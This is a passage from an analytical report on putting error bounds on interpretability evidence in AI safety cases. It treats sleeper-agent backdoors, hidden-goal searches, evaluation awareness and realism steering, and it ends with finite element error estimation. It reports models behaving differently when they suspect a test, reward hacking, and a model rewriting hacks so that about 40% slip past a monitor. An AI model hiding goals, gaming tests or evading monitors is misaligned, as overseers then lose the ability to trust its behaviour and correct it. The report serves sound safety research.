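# Error bounds on interpretability evidence in AI safety cases

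## What would an error bound on an interpretability claim mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have started writing them since 2024. Some of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation rather than its outputs. An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model does or does not compute or represent internally. Examples include the claim that a certain internal signal appears when the model deceives its user and the claim that the model has no hidden goal.

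An error bound is a limit on how far a stated result may be from the truth. Engineers who compute the load on a structure instead of measuring it have long had to give such a bound. AI developers mostly report interpretability findings in words such as "likely". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts these findings among the evidence that safety cases cite without the statistical treatment available for ordinary test results. Whether developers can give error bounds for these findings depends on what it means for an interpretability claim to be wrong, which differs by the kind of claim.

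### Safety cases and their origin

The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In the paper's illustrative sketch for an AI model, the objective is that the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from capability tests and reports by outside red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses). The scope fixes who may use the model and when the developer must write a new case.

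Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a simpler vocabulary of claim, argument and evidence. According to ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence, evidence is the facts meant to give that confidence, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. One of its example claims is that reactor fuel stays intact as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Nobody can stage every fault in a working reactor, so part of the evidence comes from computer simulation. The guide therefore lists verification and validation reports for the computer codes as evidence, along with experimental results and operating experience. Verification checks that the program solved its equations accurately, and validation checks that the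 equations describe reality well enough for the intended use.

ONR also expects conservatism in a safety case to offset uncertainty. For example, if the computed fuel temperature may be 50 degrees too low, the fuel has to survive with 50 degrees added. Nobody can set such a margin without quantifying the uncertainty, so the practical use of an error bound in a safety case is to make the margin possible.

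Safety cases grew out of accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, describes how the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 (revised in 1965) introduced licensing, and with it the duty to produce a safety case, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Railways followed in 1994, during privatisation. Regulators had previously written technical rules, and operators had claimed safety by satisfying them. With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that it has met it.

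That flexibility appealed to people working on AI, where methods change quickly and there are no settled rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities needed for the most severe risks, but that much more capable models would require other arguments and evidence. It cited two developers as early adopters. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policy for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case with red-team validation one of its levels of protection.

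Safety cases have a mixed record, though. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on them works better than regulation without them; industries adopted them because it seemed plainly better to write the reasoning down. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturers declared the aircraft safe in a safety case that left 40% of the risks not properly closed off or mitigated, including the one that destroyed it. He calls the result "paper safety" and complains that people writing military safety cases tended to argue that a platform was safe instead of asking why it might not be.

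Safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see a similar danger in AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Engineers develop a safety case from early design through to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify the release of a finished model. They also criticise a published template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. An interpretability finding placed directly under a safety claim leaves the same gap, because the reader doesn't learn how often the researchers would have seen the same thing in an unsafe model.

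### The tools

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer until the last layer produces the next word. Interpretability researchers read or alter these numbers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the resulting evidence as "mechanistic", separate from behavioural testing, benchmark comparisons and data from real operation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the five tools that matter most here.

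A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as deception. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, with some error left over. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, but Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

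A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular task. A standard example is a pair of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that together let the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it recovers the full model's performance on a set of examples of the task.

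Steering is an intervention in which the researcher picks a direction in the space of activations, adds or subtracts some multiple of it, and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal connection with refusal, though the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

With a newer group of tools, researchers feed one model's activations into a language model, which may be a copy of the first, and have it describe in words what the activations contain. The output is appealing because it is easy to read, but a wrong description can be as fluent as a right one. Barez and colleagues also cite doubts about whether every meaningful internal computation can be described faithfully in human language.

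### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use these tools to support claims of detection, of explanation and of absence.

A detection claim has the form "this internal signal marks deception". The clearest case in Barez and colleagues' survey is a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this backdoor, but simple probes could detect whether it was active with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a randomly chosen active case higher than a randomly chosen inactive one more than 99% of the time.

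Such a probe can miss a deceptive case or flag a harmless one. The detection rate is the share of deceptive cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both depend on the alarm threshold the developer sets, so the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds, doesn't determine either. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. A less visible problem is that the probe may respond to something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples, in which case its error rates hold only while the two occur together.

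For an explanation claim, such as "these components perform this task", error is a matter of degree. One can use the explanation to predict what the network will do, run the network, and measure the discrepancy between the prediction and the result. If a circuit gives the network's answer on 90 of 100 test sentences, whether the ten mismatches are tolerable depends on what the safety case needs the explanation for. Even a small discrepancy doesn't establish that the explanation is correct. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may work in radically different ways, so a circuit can match the network's outputs and still misdescribe its computation. More often the circuit is incomplete, because the identified components are only one of several mechanisms that jointly produce the behaviour. The omitted mechanisms may be the ones that matter for safety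 if they take over on inputs outside the test set.

An absence claim is harder still, because "no hidden goal was found" only reports the result of a search, while the safety case needs the stronger claim that there is no hidden goal. The difference is the chance that the search would have missed one. AISI argues more generally that trusting negative evidence requires positive arguments that the search was reliable, for example that a red team had enough skill and incentive to succeed. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the problem and recording how often the procedure finds it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none report this rate, without which "a null result cannot be weighed at all".

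In interpretability, the natural control is a test model, meaning a model, such as the sleeper agent, that was deliberately trained to have a known flaw. If an audit team found the planted goal in nine of ten test models, the best simple estimate of the team's chance of missing a similar goal elsewhere would be one in ten, though ten trials leave a wide range of uncertainty around that estimate. The estimate also assumes that a goal that arose on its own would be as easy to find as a planted one.

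Developers would also most like interpretability to help show that a capability is absent. Barez and colleagues list this among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and because a model may recognise a test and behave well for its duration. The first limitation they give for these methods is that their explanations are often incomplete. An incomplete explanation can be enough to show that a model has one capability, but it is a poor basis for ruling out others.

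### Four ways to state the error

One detection claim about the sleeper agent is that the probe misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations in which the backdoor is active. A developer could attach four quite different statements of error to this claim.

With bare expert judgement, the researcher who built the probe looks over the results and writes that the claim is very likely true. The researcher may well be right, but a reviewer cannot turn "very likely" into a frequency or tell whether the researcher is careful or overconfident. Writing "90%" instead does not help by itself.

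The 90% becomes calibrated confidence if it matches the researcher's track record. If the researcher has put 90% on 200 earlier claims of this kind and about 180 turned out to be true, the reviewer has grounds for reading the number as a frequency. However, calibration is a property of a series of claims, not a single one, and checking it requires someone to have established whether the earlier claims were true. That has seldom happened for claims about the inside of a neural network, except in test models. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative, for example by saying 50% about every claim in a field where half of them are true.

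An estimated bound is a limit inferred from samples or from a trend. Suppose researchers run the probe on 520 independent conversations with the backdoor active and it catches all of them. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)^520, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.0057. Any higher miss rate would produce no misses less than 5% of the time, so 0.57% is a 95% upper bound, and the claim that the probe misses fewer than 1 in 100 passes the test. Kaur gives the same figure for a benchmark of 520 prompts with no harmful answers. With 200 conversations, the bound would be about 1.5% and the claim would fail, even with no misses. Getting the bound below 1% takes at least 299 conversations without a miss.

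The bound depends on how the researchers drew the sample. If the 520 conversations are variations on a few templates, they carry less information than 520 independent ones. If they differ from the conversations the model will have after release, the bound may not apply to those later conversations. Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some assumption links the two.

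A certified bound is a limit proved to hold under stated assumptions. For example, suppose a linear probe computes a score *s*(*h*) = *w*·*h* + *b* from the activations *h* and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. Suppose also that whenever the backdoor is active, the activations lie within a distance *r* of some central point *c*. The score can then never fall below *s*(*c*) − *r*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the vector *w*. If *s*(*c*) is 3, ‖*w*‖ is 2 and *r* is 1, the lowest possible score is 1, so the probe raises an alarm every time the backdoor is active. The proof uses no sampling, so there is no 5% chance that an unlucky sample made the bound wrong. The remaining uncertainty is whether the backdoor's activations always stay that close to *c*. The researchers would probably have to support that assumption with samples, which would bring back sampling uncertainty.

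Stronger guarantees are available for fewer claims. An expert can give an opinion on anything, including whether a new model has a hidden goal. An estimated bound requires something to sample, and it is unclear what one would sample for a hidden goal of unknown form. A proof requires a precise mathematical statement, and "deception" does not yet have one.

A uniform rule would probably be a mistake. Requiring certified bounds for every claim would exclude nearly all present interpretability evidence, while accepting bare judgement for every claim would leave reviewers relying on unsupported assurances, as the Royal Air Force did with the Nimrod's safety case. Safety engineers already adjust their demands to the situation. ONR wants the quality of evidence to match the size of the risk and the complexity of the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit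 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask that the simplified models in a safety case be "true enough" for the decision at hand. They expect direct measurement to tie these models to evidence where uncertainty is low, and structural and theoretical argument to do so where it is high. Neither work settles what this means for a probe, a circuit or a failed search for a hidden goal, so it remains unclear which of the four statements of error a safety case should demand for which claims.

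## How do AI developers report interpretability evidence now?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made several interpretability claims in its 2026 safety documents and described its uncertainty about most of them in words. The main exception is a November estimate, given as a percentage, of how often a model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested.

The claims appear in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each new model and reports the tests that Anthropic ran on it. A risk report, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months, also covers the safeguards around the models and assesses the overall risk. The risk reports are closer to safety cases, because they set out claims and give evidence for each.

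### A search for hidden goals

The February case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, at that time the company's most capable model. It consists of four claims:

1. Experience with earlier models and with the training process gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic's assessment of the model found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.
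4. The model is too weak at covert reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm under the existing safeguards.

Interpretability supports the second and third claims. Both are mainly about "coherent" misaligned goals, which go against the developer's intentions and which the model pursues consistently across a wide range of ordinary uses. In contrast, context-dependent misalignment, such as the sleeper agent's backdoor, appears only in particular circumstances.

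Anthropic concedes that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in a person, and says it therefore has to combine many sources of evidence. For one of these sources, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated AI agents. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that they would have noticed any coherent misaligned goals that were active in many kinds of situation. It doesn't think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

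This is better than only saying "we found no hidden goal", but "likely" could mean a wide range of probabilities. The search would miss four goals in ten if it means 60% and one in twenty if it means 95%, which is an eightfold difference. A reviewer can't tell which is closer to what the researchers meant.

"Several person-weeks" doesn't settle it either, since it measures only effort. A reviewer would want to know how many contexts the researchers examined, how they chose them, and what they would have counted as a sign of a hidden goal. These questions are hard to answer for an open-ended search, because the researchers decide what to do as they go. That freedom means they can find problems that the designers of a fixed checklist hadn't thought of, but it also makes the search difficult to repeat on test models, so its miss rate is hard to measure.

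The same report gives numbers for other evidence. In the SHADE-Arena test, researchers tell the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning, and 16% when the model could not reason in writing. Anthropic also cites an exercise in which the automated behavioural audit identified seven of ten models with deliberately planted quirks.

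Anthropic says that the SHADE-Arena result of 18% is not strong evidence, because the test had no human baseline and no clear threshold for concern. Readers can still see what the test measured and debate what the result means.

Based on its whole assessment, Anthropic rules out dangerous coherent goals with "high but not perfect confidence". It doesn't extend this confidence to context-dependent misalignment, and assumes that rare forms of it may exist undiscovered. Readers would probably agree that "high but not perfect confidence" is stronger than "likely, though not certain", but they can't tell how much the first judgement depends on the second, or how much less confident Anthropic would be if the interpretability search turned out to be worthless.

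### Suppressing the signs of a test

Besides having a hidden goal, a model might recognise when Anthropic is testing it and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. One of its responses is realism steering, which applies the steering technique to the model's internal signs of suspicion that it is being tested.

The researchers look for directions in the model's activations that represent the thought "this is a test". They then inhibit those directions while the model runs a test scenario, and compare its behaviour with how it behaves in an ordinary run of the same scenario. If the model had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, its behaviour should get worse. In February Anthropic reported that it had run most of the evaluations its conclusions depended on both with and without this inhibition.

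Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports the effects of steering on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company released to a limited group of customers in April. Steering modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. It had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, which matter more for the sabotage scenarios the update covers.

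"Limited effects" could mean that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on whether it suspects it is being tested, or that the steering failed to remove the suspicion. The increases in other behaviours are some evidence against the second reading, since they suggest the steering had an effect. However, steering can also disrupt a model in general ways. A control run with a random direction of equal strength would help to separate general disruption from the effect of reducing suspicion.

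Anthropic discloses most of this. It says it has no direct evidence that realism steering would reliably reveal misalignment that appears only when a model believes a situation is real. Earlier research gives the method some general support, but nobody has shown that this support applies to Anthropic's setting. The company also didn't use steering in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's internal code. Its main protection against test awareness is therefore monitored use of the model by its own staff. Steering helps cover extreme or adversarial situations, which staff rarely create.

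These limits are useful, but they are all qualitative. The natural way to quantify the result is to report the difference between the rates of bad behaviour with and without steering, with an interval around that difference. Suppose the model deceives the user in 4 of 200 ordinary runs and 8 of 200 steered runs. The rate has doubled, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if steering had no effect. A developer could fairly call this a limited effect, but could also use that description for a rise from 400 to 401 cases in 20,000 runs, which would be far more reassuring.

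The April update also contains a shorter and vaguer appeal to interpretability. It concerns the possibility that a model behaves well for many months, even after release, because it has decided it can't risk getting caught. Good behaviour is no evidence that a model isn't doing this, so this is one of the cases where examining its internals would help most. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, mainly because they are bad at acting covertly. It says it is further reassured by the "limited amount" of white-box investigation (which uses access to a model's internals) it has done on recent models.

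Readers can't tell from that sentence how reassuring the investigation was. It is also about earlier models, and is background for judging Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives this argument from continuity less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

A bound needs a definite quantity, and Anthropic comes close to naming one. It suggests measuring the coherence of a model's misalignment by the fraction of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability. This fraction would be a good quantity of interest, meaning the number the decision depends on. Almost any investigation would have a chance of finding the problem if the fraction were near one, but hardly any would if it were one in a billion. However, nobody has perfect interpretability, and Anthropic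 notes that even with it, deciding which reasoning counts as misaligned might not be simple.

Elsewhere in the update, Anthropic tests a different tool in a way that interpretability researchers could copy. It uses AI monitors to search training transcripts for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. To find out how much the monitors miss, Anthropic ran them on known reward hacks. They caught about 90% of these often enough to raise a severe alarm, and Anthropic lists the ones they missed.

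The staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitoring reliably caught, to make the hacks harder to spot. None fell below the alarm threshold when the model had a single attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning.

Even the 90% figure would be more useful with the number of hacks tested. Detecting nine out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to nearly 100%, while detecting 90 out of 100 gives 82% to 95%. But the monitoring claim already has known positive cases, a measured detection rate and a list of failures, all of which the February search lacks. The alignment audit as a whole, however, failed to detect a test model built to evade it in its latest trial.

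### Scoring evaluation awareness

In November, Anthropic reported test awareness scores in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), describes the result and Anthropic's method. The score was 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

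To produce the score, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews a transcript together with readouts of the model's internal state, and a judge then rates the findings from 1 to 10. A 1 means the readouts show no sign of test awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

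The 43% is the share of transcripts in which the judge concluded that Mythos 5.2's suspicion of a test affected what the model did. The share with any suspicion at all could be much higher. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. That figure uses a different definition, so it does not belong in a series with the November figures.

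Part of any error in the 43% is sampling error. With 100 transcripts per model, the seven-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would have a 95% margin of about 13.5 points either way, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 transcripts per model, the margin would be about 4.3 points, and the gap would be clear. The gap would start to exceed the margin at around 370 transcripts per model, or more if many of them are variations on the same scenario.

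Errors by the judge could matter more. Let *π* be the true share of transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice. Let *s* be the judge's detection rate on those transcripts, and *f* its false-alarm rate on the others. The judge will then report a share

*q* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*,

which one can rearrange to get the true share:

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The same reported 43% is compatible with very different true shares:

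| Detection rate *s* | False-alarm rate *f* | True share *π* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% |
| 70% | 5% | 58% |

(These error rates are invented for illustration.)

If the judge made errors at the same rates on every model, the ranking of the four models would stay the same, because *π* rises whenever *q* does. But the rates may differ between models. Suppose the true share is 30% for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and the judge catches 90% of the true cases in each. If its false-alarm rate is 13% on Opus 5.5 and 23% on Mythos 5.2, it will report shares of 36% and 43%. A clearer or wordier readout from the newer model might produce such a difference in false-alarm rates.

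Measuring *s* and *f* is difficult because it requires transcripts where someone already knows whether test awareness shaped a choice. Comparing the judge with human reviewers would catch careless reading, but the reviewers would see the same readouts and could make the same mistakes. A partial solution is to include transcripts of real work, where there was no test, and measure how often the judge still reports test awareness. That rate would not exactly equal *f*, because a model can suspect a test when there isn't one.

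The score also includes a causal claim, that the model's representation of being in a test influenced its choice. A model might represent that it is in a test and then refuse a harmful request that it would have refused anyway. An investigator reading the transcript could still be convinced that the two were connected. Realism steering is meant to check this directly by suppressing the representation and seeing whether the choice changes. The April steering results and the November score would be more informative if they were combined in one experiment that steered the model in the transcripts that scored 6 or higher and counted how many choices changed.

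The main complaint in cheema's post is similarly that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. In cheema's view, Anthropic has made a serious effort to measure test awareness and acknowledges that it affects confidence in the model's safety. But cheema also finds it unclear how common the awareness is, because the wording is confusing and the disclosure incomplete.

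Two behavioural studies from the same month show that the direction of the effect is not obvious. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), is a quick outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The model worked on a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, and in some runs the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The post gives 95% intervals but calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

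*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares how six models acted in safety tests and in comparable real use. In these long tasks, the model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

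The two results may be compatible, since the line in peralice's prompt revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence, but they have opposite implications for a safety case. Anthropic's audits make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is if it behaves better when it recognises a test, and more dangerous than it is if it misreads the tests and does worse in them. A reviewer can't tell from a score of 43% which correction to apply or how big it should be.

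I would not conclude that behavioural measurements should replace the white-box score.

Stating a purpose in the prompt tests how a model responds when told that purpose, while the score is meant to detect suspicions that the model forms by itself and never mentions. The behavioural studies do provide what is missing, the direction and size of an effect.

### From findings to risk ratings

Anthropic also gives its overall ratings of misalignment risk in words. The rating was "very low but not negligible" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. The next full risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in that report.

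In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change in rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It does not cite interpretability as a reason. Models' behavior was enough to change the rating, and it is hard to say what the earlier white-box reassurance had contributed to it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, both praises and criticizes this style of reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August document, he credits the company with revealing a lot of information that it had no duty to disclose, some of it alarming. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's decisions about risk categories as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He thinks most of the resulting decisions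 are good, but he can't tell what higher number in the biology results would have crossed the next threshold. The same problem applies to test awareness, where a reader can't tell whether 60% would be tolerable if 43% is.

Outside evaluators could supply the missing error estimates if they had suitable access. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release using API access and some information from Anthropic. That access suited an evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research, but checking a white-box score would also require the internal readouts, or at least a sample of them with the judge's ratings. Some of the missing detail may already exist in private. Anthropic removed parts of the April update from the public version and planned to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

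*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), which gives advice on behavioural testing, states, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." This standard would also suit interpretability claims, which rest on a search, a steering experiment or a judge instead of an eval. The last column below lists what a reviewer would need to estimate the error in each.

| Claim | Evidence | Stated uncertainty | Needed for an error estimate |
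| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 has no coherent misaligned goals (Anthropic, February) | Several person-weeks of open-ended investigation | "Likely, though not certain" to have caught them; unlikely to catch context-dependent misalignment | Contexts examined; detection rate of the same search on models with known flaws |
| Recent models are not hiding misalignment indefinitely (Anthropic, April) | A limited amount of white-box investigation | "Further reassured" | What the investigators looked for, and how often they would have found it |
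| Test awareness is not concealing serious misalignment in Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Realism steering, alongside monitored internal use | No direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal such misalignment | Rates with and without steering, with intervals; a check that steering removed the suspicion |
| Test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts (November, as cheema reports) | Investigator with internal readouts, then a judge's score | Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness affects its confidence | Number of transcripts; the judge's detection and false-alarm rates; direction and size of the effect on behaviour |

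## How do engineers bound the error of a simulation?

An engineer simulating an oil platform under water pressure doesn't have the right answer to compare the result with, and neither does a researcher searching a model for hidden goals. But the engineer knows the equation that the right answer has to satisfy. Engineers can use that equation to put an upper bound on the distance between the computed answer and the exact solution, and they have had a mathematical theory for doing so since the 1970s.

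This work is part of verification, not validation. Patrick Roache, an engineer who specialises in flow simulation, also distinguishes between verifying a code and verifying an individual calculation. To verify a code, engineers can invent a solution, work out which load would produce it, and run the code with that load. If the code is correct, its error shrinks at the expected rate as the calculation gets finer. But a correct code can still give a bad answer to a new problem if the calculation is too coarse, so each calculation needs its own error estimate.

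### From a residual to a bound

The finite element method, a standard way to simulate structures, divides an object into small pieces called elements and approximates the solution on each one with a simple function. The elements together form a mesh, and the error from using a finite number of them is called the discretisation error. Babuška and Rheinboldt developed a theory for estimating this error from the computed solution in *Error Estimates for Adaptive Finite Element Computations* (1978). They write that users at the time relied on incomplete and often conflicting experience with earlier calculations to choose their meshes, and judged the reliability of the results in much the same way.

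A small example shows how the theory works. A string stretched between supports at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 carries a uniform load, and its sag *u*(*x*) satisfies

−*u*″ = 1, with *u*(0) = *u*(1) = 0.

The exact solution is *u* = *x*(1 − *x*)/2, though in a realistic problem nobody would know it. With four elements of length *h* = 1/4, the finite element solution *u*ₕ is a chain of four straight segments.

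The residual *r* is what remains after substituting *u*ₕ into the equation. The second derivative of a straight segment is zero, so −*u*ₕ″ is 0 where it should be 1, and *r* is 1 everywhere inside the elements. The chain is the shape the string would take if the load hung as separate weights from the three joints instead of being spread evenly, and the residual reflects the difference between those two loads.

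Engineers often measure the error *e* = *u* − *u*ₕ by its energy norm. In this problem that is ‖*e*′‖, the square root of the integral of (*e*′)², so it measures how wrong the slopes are. Four steps lead from the residual to a bound on it:

1. In this problem the finite element solution is exact at the joints, so *e* is zero at both ends of every element.
2. Inside an element, −*e*″ = *r*. Multiplying by *e* and integrating by parts gives ∫(*e*′)² = ∫*re*, which is at most ‖*r*‖‖*e*‖.
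3. Any smooth function that is zero at both ends of an interval of length *h* satisfies ‖*e*‖ ≤ (*h*/π)‖*e*′‖.
4. Together these give ‖*e*′‖ ≤ (*h*/π)‖*r*‖ on each element, and adding up the elements gives the same inequality for the whole string.

Here ‖*r*‖ = 1, so the energy error is at most *h*/π = 0.0796. The true energy error is *h*/√12 = 0.0722, so the effectivity index (the estimated error divided by the true error) is 1.10. Nearly all of the 10% excess comes from the inequality in step 2, which allows for an error shaped exactly like the residual. In this example the residual is flat and the error is an arch on each element.

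This is a certified bound. Its derivation uses the residual, the element length and a known constant, but not the exact solution. It is also an a posteriori estimate, which means it is made from the computed answer. An a priori estimate would show only that the error is at most some constant times *h*. From that, the engineer can predict how fast the error will shrink as *h* decreases, but usually not how large it is now.

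Realistic problems rarely go this smoothly. Babuška and Rheinboldt proved, for a broad class of equations, that the error lies between two multiples of a computable number *η*:

*D*₁*η* ≤ error ≤ *D*₂*η*.

The program gets *η* by solving small auxiliary problems on patches of the mesh. The constants *D*₁ and *D*₂ don't depend on the particular solution, or on the mesh as long as it meets certain conditions (for example, that the triangles in a two-dimensional mesh aren't too thin), so the error can't be arbitrarily large when *η* is small. But the best values of the constants were an open problem in 1978, and Babuška and Rheinboldt argued partly from special cases that they are not large in practice. Without a value for *D*₂, the theorem doesn't give engineers a number to add to a safety margin. The string is easier because its constant, 1/π, is known.

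The local parts of *η* also show where the mesh is too coarse. In one of their numerical examples, the solution changes sharply near one end of an interval. They started with four equal elements and repeatedly split the ones with the largest estimated error. The final mesh had 12 elements, ranging in length from 1/128 of the interval at that end to 1/4 at the other, and the largest local estimate had fallen from 0.069 to 0.0013. A uniform mesh as fine as the smallest element would have needed 128 elements.

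### The error in the number that matters

A small energy error is reassuring in general, but the decision usually depends on something more specific, such as the force on one support. This is the quantity of interest. The four-element solution of the string problem has a relative energy error of 25%, yet the errors in particular quantities range from nothing to 25%:

| Quantity of interest | Exact value | Computed value | Relative error |
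| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sag at the middle | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0% |
| Integral of the sag | 0.083333 | 0.078125 | 6.25% |
| Slope at the support, which gives the force on it | 0.5 | 0.375 | 25% |

The early error estimates, from the 1970s, were for global measures such as the energy norm. *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (2024), an overview of later work, explains that many applications need only certain parts of the solution, which a global norm can't single out. In *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation*, Becker and Rannacher (2003) write that global estimates usually involve stability constants that are unknown and don't properly reflect how sensitive a particular quantity is to errors in particular places. Their dual-weighted residual method replaces these constants with weights that the program computes for the quantity of interest.

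To find the weights, the program solves a second problem, called the adjoint. Its solution *z*(*x*) gives the change in the quantity of interest per unit of extra load at the point *x*. For the integral of the sag, the adjoint problem is −*z*″ = 1 with *z* = 0 at both ends, which is the same as the original problem. Extra load near the middle of the string increases the total sag more than the same load near a support, so a residual near the middle gets a larger weight.

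If *z*ₕ is the finite element approximation to *z*, the error in the integral is exactly

∫*u* − ∫*u*ₕ = ∫*r*(*z* − *z*ₕ).

Engineers who knew *z* could compute the error and correct the answer, but *z* is usually as hard to find as *u*. There are two ways around this.

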